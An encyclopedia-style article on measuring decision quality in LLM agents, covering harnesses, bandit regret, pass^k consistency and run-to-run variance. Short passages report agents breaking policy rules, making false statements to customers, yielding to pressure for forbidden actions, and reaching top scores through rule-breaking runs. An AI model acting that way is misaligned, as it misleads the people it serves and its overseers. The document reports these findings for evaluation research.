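# Quantitative metrics for decision-making ability in LLM-based agents

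## Agents, decisions and metrics

Quantitative metrics for decision-making measure how well a language model agent chooses its actions. Such an agent is built around a large language model, a program that learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can answer questions on its own, but when connected to tools it can also search a database or buy a plane ticket. It then has to decide what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times in a single task. Most tests of agents record only whether the agent finished the task. Decision-making metrics assess the choices along the way, such as whether the agent considered enough alternatives or kept acting on outdated information.

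### The agent loop

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an LLM-based agent as a language model plus the software that lets it run in a loop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe one turn of that loop in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The model produces text, often including reasoning, that revises a plan, takes an action or prepares an answer. If the text requests a tool, the software runs it, and the result or error message becomes part of the model's next input. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

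The software around the model is usually called the *harness*. It consists of the prompts, memory, tools and the code that runs the loop. Terms vary, but Kirgis and colleagues call this software the scaffold and reserve "evaluation harness" for the system that hosts and grades a test.

### A travel booking as a series of decisions

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight from Boston to Denver and two nights in a hotel, for under $900. The agent has one tool each for flights, hotels and payment, and it can also message the traveller.

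The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: which seats are really free, the limit on the traveller's card, and the traveller's wishes, stated or not. An *action* is one tool call or one message. An *observation* is what the agent receives in return, such as a list of fares. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, for instance 1 if the final bookings meet the traveller's wishes and 0 otherwise. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one run. The *policy* is the rule, explicit or not, that the agent uses to pick an action from what it has seen.

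The agent never sees the state directly, a condition known as *partial observability*. It cannot know that the traveller hates early departures until it asks, or that the last cheap seat sold a minute ago until the payment fails. So a question or a second search can be a good action even though it books nothing.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a widely used test of this form. Its airline part has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see, and the agent can reach the database only through thirteen tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final version and checks that the agent told the customer everything required. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025)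 points out that the database tools respond deterministically but the simulated customer does not, so the same policy can produce many trajectories on one task.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) gives the formal version for a successor test, τ²-bench. It models the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives observations instead of the state. A single observation may leave out something important, so the policy uses the whole history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where o is an observation and a is an action. It assigns a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to each possible next action. The goal is to maximise the average reward over the trajectories that the policy generates. The reward is a single 0 or 1 given at the end, so it scores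 all the decisions in the conversation together.

### Why a score belongs to a model and its harness

In practice the model rarely receives the raw history, because the harness trims and summarises it and adds instructions. If c stands for that preparation, the action comes from π(aₜ | c(hₜ)), so changing c can change the action even when the model stays the same. For example, a harness that drops old messages to save space may drop the one about early departures, and even an excellent model could then book the 6 a.m. flight.

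In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often affects the score at least as much as the model does on long tasks, among models of similar strength. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, a commercial one. The scores of six leading models under the standard harness spanned only 4.9 points.

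Comparisons of this sort usually rest on one run per combination, even though an agent's score varies from run to run. To measure that variation, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a related test, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same agent also changed 13%. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) likewise found that three models ranked in the same order under three harness settings, and that the settings mainly affected stability between runs. The model clearly matters, because *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one minimal harness's score on SWE-bench rose from 52.8% to 76.8% when a newer Claude model replaced an older one.

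The strong thesis therefore looks doubtful as a general rule. The evidence better supports a weaker one, that the effect of a harness depends on the model inside it. Liu and Han found that the harness OpenCode trailed its two rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model, and led one of them by 14 points with another model on a different set of tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. One model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% of cases correct) and the least compliant when it had to find the rules by searching (82.1%). Because the sample was small, the study calls its evidence for differing harness effects suggestive. Still, these results are enough to support the position of *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, that a model's score means little unless its harness is specified.

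### The five-option bandit

A booking combines the difficulties of language, arithmetic, company rules and an unpredictable customer. Researchers study repeated choice by itself with the *bandit*, a problem named after the slot machine. The agent faces several options with unknown average rewards, picks one each round, and sees only that option's reward.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues used a five-button problem in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* that has become a standard reference point. One button pays 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.4; otherwise they pay nothing. The main experiments ran for 100 rounds. An agent that always pressed the best button would collect 60 on average, and one that pressed at random would collect 44, since its average reward per round would be (0.6 + 4 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.44. The reward lost by not always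 taking the best available action is called *regret*.

The difficulty is dividing rounds between *exploration*, acting to gain information that may improve later choices, and *exploitation*, acting on the information already gathered. A simple algorithm called Greedy explores too little. It presses every button once, then always presses the button with the highest average so far. With probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), about 0.35, the best button pays nothing on its single trial while at least one other button pays. The best button's average is then 0, and Greedy never presses it again, because the average of a button that has paid at least once can never fall back to 0.

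### Finishing a task and choosing well

Two agents could complete the Denver booking in different ways. One compares fares, asks about departure times and then pays. The other repeats the same search fifteen times and buys the first flight on the list, which happens to suit. Both earn a reward of 1, so the final reward does not show whether the evidence an agent had justified its choice. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) treats that question as separate from how the agent reasons and acts.

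In some τ-bench tasks, the correct result is to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) showed that an agent that does nothing therefore succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model when Yao and colleagues released the test, succeeded on about 35%.

An agent can also complete a task while breaking rules or misleading the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined the τ-bench successes of three models for broken rules and false statements to the customer, and judged 27–78% of those successes to be corrupt in this sense. The exact range is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, though the researchers checked 131 cases by hand. Waste is easier to measure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues,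 2025) compared two web-browsing agents whose accuracy differed by two percentage points. Running the test cost $171 with one and $1,577 with the other.

Failures can mislead too, because the task itself may be faulty. When Kirgis and colleagues read the records of 13 agents on the airline tasks, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a "correct" answer that contradicted the airline's own policy. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

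Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds matters even if customers care about results, because a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a lucky or improper success predicts that poorly. Luck can also distort scores in the bandit task. Over 100 rounds, chance alone moves the total reward by about 5 points in either direction, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues could afford only 10 or 20 runs per setup. On their median-reward measure, GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 0.63, ahead of the 0.47 of the only setup they considered successful. Yet in half of its runs, the plain version never pressed the best button after the midpoint. Its higher score was due to luck and would not last in a longer game.

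### Ability, tendency and outcome

An *outcome* is what happened in a run: the trip is booked, or the buttons yielded 57. An *ability* is what an agent can do when a task demands it. A *tendency* is what an agent is inclined to do, and it shows most clearly where no choice is objectively correct. If the traveller said nothing about refunds, an agent that pays $40 extra for a refundable ticket shows more caution than one that buys the cheaper ticket, but not more ability.

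*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses different formulas for abilities and tendencies. More ability raises an agent's chance of success, P, and never lowers it. The standard formula is P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the agent's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is the steepness of the change from failure to success. As θ increases, P rises from 0 to 1, and it equals 0.5 when ability matches difficulty. For a tendency, θ measures the tendency's strength, and the formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that P is proportional to σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)). Success is then likely only when the tendency is neither too weak (θ below b₁) nor too strong (θ above b₂).

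Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. Both earn less on average than they would with the middle option, though both may be able to calculate the averages. The middle option is correct only if the goal is to maximize the average payoff. Without that goal, preferring the certain $10 reflects an attitude to risk rather than a mistake.

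The distinction between ability and tendency matters in practice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted task success more accurately from abilities and tendencies together than from either alone. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gives models access to dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that general capability had little relation to the tendency to misuse those tools. In the airline records, Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade.

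### What a metric has to specify

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines a metric as a mathematical function that quantifies some criterion, and warns against confusing the two. For example, "chooses well" is a criterion, and "share of rounds in which the agent pressed the best button" is one possible metric for it. Anyone who treats them as the same can't ask whether the metric fits the criterion, which is the problem of *construct validity*.

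A usable metric for an agent's decisions has to specify at least four things. The first is the environment, including the harness and any limits on time or tokens. For example, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran an easier bandit, with four buttons that each give a reward with probability 0.75 or 0.25, and a good score there is much weaker evidence of skill than the same score on the five-button version.

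Results also depend on which quantity is recorded, because two correct measures of the same behavior can give very different numbers. Suppose an agent presses the best of the five buttons in 70 rounds out of 100 and spreads the rest over the others. Its share of best choices is 70%. With an average reward of 0.6 from the best button and 0.4 from the others, its expected reward per round is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

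Scoring the agent against a *reference policy*, a known strategy, gives such numbers a scale. Random pressing earns 0.44 per round, or 73% of the 0.6 that the best possible policy earns, so "73% of the maximum" can describe an agent with no skill. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test of exploration in changing environments, addresses this by scoring random choice as 0% and optimal choice as 100%. On that scale the 70-round agent would get (0.54 − 0.44) / (0.60 − 0.44), or about 63%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, picked the best action in 30.67% of cases on AdaExploreBench but scored only 8.13% after calibration, even with partial credit for near misses.

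The last step is aggregation, which combines the results of many runs into one number. Yao and colleagues use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task in four trials out of five, its estimated pass^2 is 6/10 = 0.6 and its estimated pass@2 is 1.0. Pass^k is presumably more relevant to an airline, which needs an agent to succeed consistently. Some quantities are better left out of an average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety separate from its overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average well.

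### Which dimensions to measure

Surveys disagree about which properties of an agent to evaluate. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) list agent behaviour (chiefly task completion, output quality and cost), capabilities such as planning and tool use, reliability, and safety and alignment. Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to arrive at consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Both lists include safety but define it differently. Mohammadi and colleagues include fairness and ethical conduct, while Rabanser and colleagues consider only how much damage an agent does when it breaks a constraint.

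In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) use five dimensions to examine what makes a system an agent: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) covers cost and reproducibility separately.

Researchers chose the categories in these four lists to suit what they wanted an evaluation to do, rather than deriving them from data. None of the lists gives exploration a main heading, for example, though exploration is what makes bandit problems hard. Researchers who study agents as decision-makers tend to divide the subject differently, into the quality of choices, the balance of exploration and exploitation, adaptability, the link between reasoning and action, preferences, and the safety of the agent's decisions.

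## Decision quality and regret

A good decision can turn out badly. Suppose the booking agent must choose between a $300 non-refundable ticket and a $340 refundable one, and the traveller has a 10% chance of cancelling. The non-refundable ticket costs $300 either way. The refundable one costs $340 if the trip goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't, which averages 0.9 × $340 = $306. The non-refundable ticket is therefore the better choice, since it costs $6 less on average, even if the traveller ends up cancelling and loses the $300. Judging the agent only by that cancelled trip would count a sound decision as a mistake.

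### Expected utility

The usual standard for choices under uncertainty is *expected utility*. The utility u(o) of an outcome o is a number for how much that outcome is worth to the person the agent acts for. The expected utility of an action a averages these numbers, weighting each by the probability of the outcome given the history h that the agent has seen:

EU(a | h) = Σₒ P(o | h, a) × u(o)

The best decision is the action with the highest expected utility. If utility is measured in money alone, the cheap ticket scores −300 and the refundable ticket −306, so the cheap one is better. But a traveller on a tight budget might find wasting $300 on a cancelled trip as painful as spending $400 on a real one. The cheap ticket then scores 0.9 × (−300) + 0.1 × (−400) = −310, which makes the refundable ticket the better choice. Grading the decision therefore requires first settling how much utility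 each outcome has.

The probabilities matter just as much, and they depend on what the agent knows. If the agent never asked about the traveller's plans, its choice of ticket may be reasonable given its evidence, and its real error was not asking. In a real booking, few people could say whether the chance of cancelling was 10% or 20%. A large part of the appeal of bandits is that the researcher sets the probabilities and can therefore grade every choice exactly.

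### Regret in the five-button bandit

For a game of T rounds, regret is

R = Σₜ (μ* − μₜ), with t running from 1 to T,

where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μₜ is the average reward of the option that the agent chose in round t. The formula uses averages rather than the rewards the agent received, so luck in the payouts drops out. In the five-button game, pressing the best button adds 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 to regret even if it pays nothing that time. Pressing any other button adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 even if it pays.

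Over 100 rounds, an agent that presses at random picks a wrong button about 80 times. Each wrong press adds about 0.2 to its regret, so its total is about 80 × 0.2 = 16. An agent that settles on a wrong button at the start has a regret of about 100 × 0.2 = 20. If an agent settles on a wrong button in half of its runs and on the best button in the other half, its regret is about 20 in the bad runs and 0 in the good ones, an average of 10. This average is lower than the random agent's 16, but half of the runs never recover and no single run has a regret near 10, so the spread of results is useful as well as the average.

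Regret is in one respect a harsher standard than expected utility, because it compares the agent with someone who knew the best option from the start. Even an ideal learner has some regret from the rounds it spends finding that option. Good learners differ from poor ones in how their regret grows.

### Linear and logarithmic growth

If an agent's chance of a wrong choice never falls, it loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows *linearly* with the number of rounds. This is true of all three agents above. A good learner presses the wrong buttons less and less often, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

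Regret has a theoretical lower bound. To rule out a 0.4 button as the best one, an algorithm that works on every bandit of this kind must in the long run press it at least about ln T / D times. D measures how quickly the algorithm can tell a 0.4 button from a 0.6 button by its rewards, and equals 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.081. With four such buttons and a loss of 0.2 per press, the lower bound is about 9.9 × ln T.

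| Agent | Regret after 100 rounds | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Settles on a wrong button | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Settles on a wrong button in half its runs | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Long-run floor for a good learner | – | 68 | 91 |

The first entry for the good learner is blank because the formula holds only for long games. At 100 rounds it would give 45, more than the worst possible regret of 20. Many experiments with language models can run for only about 100 rounds, which makes testing difficult because good and bad learners have had little time to differ much in regret.

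Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran standard algorithms 1,000 times each on the 100-round game. One was Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average reward for each button, given the results so far, and presses the button with the highest draw. Its regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Its scaled median reward was 0.47, not far above the 0.40 of Greedy, which explores too little. But in 48% of its runs, Greedy never pressed the best button in the second half of the game (a *suffix failure*), compared with 1% for Thompson sampling.

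### Normalised scores and reference policies

Raw regret is hard to compare between games, because it depends on their length and on the gaps between options. A *normalised score*, like the one *AdaExploreBench* uses, puts them on a common scale:

score = (agent − random) / (optimal − random)

In the five-button game, the agent that gets stuck in half its runs earns 50 on average, so its score is (50 − 44) / (60 − 44), or 37.5%. An agent that always settles on a wrong button earns 40 and scores −25%, which correctly reflects that it does worse than chance.

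The choice of the two reference policies can change which agent ranks first when a benchmark averages scores over several games, as most do. It can't change the order within a single game, because every agent's reward is rescaled in the same way. Suppose two agents play both the five-button game and the easier four-button one, where random pressing earns 37.5 in 100 rounds and the best policy earns 75.

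| | Five buttons | Four buttons | Average share of the optimum | Average normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 56 | 54 | 83% | 60% |
| Agent B | 50 | 64.5 | 85% | 55% |

B leads when scores are measured against the optimum alone, and A leads when they are also normalised so that random play scores zero. The gap between random and optimal play is 16 points in the harder game and 37.5 in the easier one, so a point earned in the harder game adds much more to the normalised score. This favours A, which is stronger in that game. Neither ranking is wrong, but if a report gives only one, readers can't see that the order depends on the choice of reference.

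### When nobody knows the best choice

The best possible decision is usually unknown outside artificial games. In a simulated booking system, a program can sometimes find it afterwards by checking every permitted combination of flights and hotels. This gives a usable upper bound on the agent's performance, but an unfair one if identifying the best combination required facts the agent had no way to learn.

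Another option is to replace the optimum with a strong known method. If Thompson sampling sets the 100% mark, an agent that beats it scores above 100%. Human work can also be the reference. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with statisticians who had entered a data-analysis competition in 2016.

When researchers have no credible estimate of the best possible score, they can still measure improvement from a fixed starting point. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program to improve, which predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each version by the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.7148, and six combinations of agent and model raised this to between 0.736 and 0.746 on average. On flights from the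 following year, the improved programs kept only a third of that gain.

The lower baseline for a score needs as much thought as the upper one. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing is a better lower baseline than one that acts at random, because doing nothing already scores 38%.

### Consistency across runs

The scores so far have been averages, which can hide how often an agent would fail a customer. Pass^k is meant to show this by measuring the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability ρ, this chance is ρᵏ. The score for a whole test is the average of ρᵏ over its tasks.

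The order of those two steps matters because pass^k can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Another agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest has the same average, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or 0.58. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when success rates vary, pass^k is at least as high as the average rate raised to the power k.

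Raising an agent's observed success rate to the eighth power gives an estimate of pass^8, the probability that it succeeds in all of eight attempts at a task, that is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this method counts some attempts more than once, as if a repeated success were a new one. Yao and colleagues introduced an estimate that instead uses the share of all possible groups of eight attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, the first method gives 0.8⁸, or 0.17. The second gives 0.10, because 12,870 of the 125,970 possible groups contain only successes.

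Pass^k rewards ability as well as consistency, since an agent that always fails scores 0 even though it is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency more directly by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The metric somewhat overstates consistency when there are few attempts. Over the five attempts they made per task, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would average 0.2 rather than 0.

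### Measurements from 2026

When Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but only about 25% on all eight of eight attempts (pass^8). Single-attempt scores have since risen a great deal. *XYEval* (2026) reports 88% to 90% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Sierra's harder *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) adds a banking domain in which agents must search 698 documents for the relevant rules. GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark was released in March, solved 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all of four attempts (pass^4). GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Part of the rise in pass^4 comes from the higher single-attempt success rate, so these figures alone don't show that GPT-5.5 is more consistent for its level of ability.

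Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months. The overall reliability score, which covers consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of web research and other general assistance. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

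The most detailed data come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026), in which each model attempted each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3, a leading open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but solved only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times.

These drops are much smaller than they would be if failures were spread evenly across tasks. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about one task in 3,500 all 20 times. Its failures are instead concentrated in certain tasks. On the tasks it didn't always solve, its success rate was about 36%, compared with 48% for Kimi-K3. Opus 5 is ahead because it solved many more tasks all 20 times. This kind of lead is also more useful, since a company could hand those tasks to the model and keep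 the others.

The model that solves the most tasks at least once may also be the least consistent. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, Grok solved 22 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none all eight times. Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 14 at least once and five all eight times. Grok therefore ranks first on pass@8 (at least one success in eight attempts), while Sol ranks first on pass^8 (success in all eight). A bank that gets a single attempt at each transfer would do better with Sol, at least on those five tasks.

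Training can raise consistency without adding much new ability. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks like those of Li and colleagues. On neobank support tasks, average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, though results got worse on 28 of the 104 tasks. Across all the tasks, the two versions were hard to tell apart on pass@5, which suggests that training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

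Two runs can also reach the same result by different steps. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical requests and found that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average agreement of 0.87. Agreement on the details they passed to those tools was only 0.69. In the booking example, the agent would search for flights and then pay in every run, but might search different dates.

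### The size of errors

Regret weights each wrong choice by the reward lost relative to the best option, whereas a success rate treats all failures equally. Suppose two agents have the same accuracy, each choosing the best option in 90 of 100 rounds. If each error loses one agent 0.02 in reward and the other 0.5, their total regrets are 0.2 and 5.

Real errors can differ by far more than that. Perrett and colleagues asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 for 20 scripts, each to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three of the scripts failed to run. Eight did about as well as the mid-ranked human experts. But two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. The causes were subtle mistakes, such as weighting the data incorrectly, in code that ran without raising an error.

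No single number describes these results well. The share of scripts that ran, 85%, doesn't measure how large their errors were. The average error of the 17 working scripts is about 19 billion standard deviations, which is far from the error of any one script, and the median would not reflect the extreme errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. A sensible report would give the typical error, the worst errors and how often the worst errors occur. Even a large set of ordinary test runs may contain no examples of rare, severe harms.

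### How many runs a comparison needs

Because agents vary between runs, a small lead may be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score, with the same setup, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs, and many published improvements are no larger than that.

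Setting the model's temperature to 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from its choice of words, didn't stop runs from diverging. In one case, two such runs produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), but then one continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

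A simple formula gives the number of runs needed for each agent:

runs ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (difference to detect)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

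Results on a single task can be even noisier. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of their six combinations 52 times. Scores for the same combination typically varied by 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst averages. When they compared two agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Detecting the widest gap between such agents would have taken about 66 runs of each. Making three attempts was still useful, because keeping the best one that followed the rules gave a clearly better program. Checking for rule violations was essential, because the seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the rules.

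The bandit has the same problem. An agent that gets stuck in half its runs has a regret of either 0 or 20 in each run, with a standard deviation of 10. In about 17% of ten-run experiments, it would get stuck in three or fewer runs and its average regret would be 6 or less. In about 5%, it would get stuck in eight or more and look no better than random pressing. Reliably distinguishing the agent from random pressing takes about 22 runs of each using regret, or about 33 using the rewards received, which also vary with the luck of the payouts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had fewer runs than that in their main experiments, so they were right not to rely on reward.

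More runs don't make up for too few tasks. If an agent attempts M tasks N times each, the variance of its average score, as an estimate of how it would do on tasks of that kind in general, is

(V + W/N) / M

where V is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance of a single attempt. Extra runs shrink only W/N. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too confident. Even with unlimited runs the error would stay near 6.5 points, because there would still be only 20 tasks.

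Comparisons are more precise when both agents attempt the same tasks, since a hard task then lowers both scores. In the Qwen comparison, the neobank scores before and after training had standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the standard error of their difference was only 1.2 points.

None of these calculations accounts for a change in the test itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reran τ²-bench with different language models playing the customer, and one agent's retail score went from 57.0% to 80.7%. More runs with the same customer model would have made that score more precise, but would not have shown how the agent scores with a different one.

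## Whether an agent explores enough

An agent that settles on a button too early can have the same regret as one that keeps trying buttons it already has good reason to drop. To tell these habits apart, researchers also measure the pattern of an agent's choices.

### What counts as exploration

Decision theory makes the idea of exploration exact by giving information a value. Let V(h) be the highest average reward that an agent with history h could earn over all the rounds after the current one. If an action reveals the result o, the value of its information is

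E[V(h, o)] − V(h)

where E is the average over the possible results. An agent explores when it picks an action at least partly for this value.

Suppose one button always pays $0.50, and a new button always pays the same unknown amount, equally likely to be $0.80 or $0.10. Trying the new button once pays $0.45 on average, $0.05 less than the known button. The agent then knows which button is better and can press it in every remaining round, for an average of (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = $0.65 per round instead of $0.50. The trial is therefore worthwhile in any round but the last. For the same reason, as *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) notes, new information is more valuable in a longer game.

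Some behaviour resembles exploration but isn't useful in this way. An agent that presses the new button in the final round because of a coin toss is acting randomly, and has no later round in which to use what it learns. When rewards are noisy, trying a promising option again may be more informative than trying another for the first time, so an agent that tries more options isn't necessarily exploring better. Some information is also irrelevant to the task. A booking agent that reads reviews of Paris hotels before arranging a trip to Denver learns something new, but nothing that could change its choice.

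An observer can see an agent's choices but not the reasons for them, so many metrics compare its choices with those of algorithms that follow a known rule.

### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

If the best of the five buttons gave no reward on its only press, while another button has given a reward on 4 of 9 presses, the greedy algorithm will never press the best button again.

UCB, short for *upper confidence bound*, explores without randomness by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average reward. In the version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the button has been pressed so far. The neglected button scores 0 + 1 = 1 and its rival scores 0.44 + 0.33 = 0.77, so UCB tries the neglected button again.

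Thompson sampling randomly draws an estimate of each button's average reward from a probability distribution that it updates after each press. At the start, every average between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After a single failure, a button's draw exceeds 0.5 with probability (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the best button still has a fair chance of another press even if its first press fails. As results accumulate, the draws cluster around the true averages and the algorithm settles on the best button.

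### Suffix failures and near-uniform choice

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, models that are now long out of date, but their measures remain in use. They combined five two-way choices into 32 prompt designs:

- a story about buttons or one about advertisements
- neutral wording or a hint to balance exploration and exploitation
- a full list of past rounds or a summary for each button
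- a single choice as the answer or a probability for every option
- an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning first

GPT-3.5 played 20 runs of 100 rounds with each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, which took about 200,000 queries. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much, so it played only 10 runs with each of 10 combinations.

Reward was too noisy over so few runs, so the researchers relied on three other statistics. *Suffix failure frequency* at round t is the share of runs in which the agent never picks the best option from round t to the end. They usually set t at the halfway point. An agent that never returns to the best option can't discover its mistake, so a longer game would not help.

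A random agent would pass this test, since its chance of missing the best button for 50 rounds is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. The second statistic, *K × MinFrac*, detects near-uniform choice. MinFrac is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen option, and multiplying it by the number of options, K, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If the least-pressed of five buttons received 8 of 100 presses, K × MinFrac is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. K × MinFrac should start high and fall as the agent learns which buttons to avoid.

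*GreedyFrac* is the share of rounds in which the agent picks an option with the highest average reward so far. The table gives all three statistics for the 100-round game. Its median reward is rescaled so that 0 means an average of 0.4 per round and 1 means 0.6.

| Agent | Median reward | Suffix failures | K × MinFrac | GreedyFrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
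| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary, reasoning, answers as probabilities | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary, reasoning with an extra reminder | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 |

At temperature 1, plain GPT-4 earned even more than its misleading 0.63 at temperature 0, although four of its ten runs were suffix failures. The median doesn't reflect those failures because it falls among the six better runs. In those six, the agent had mostly found the best button early, while Thompson sampling was still comparing buttons.

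In a 500-round game, plain GPT-4 at temperature 0 had suffix failures in more than 60% of 20 runs, and as a result its reward dropped well below that of the two exploring algorithms.

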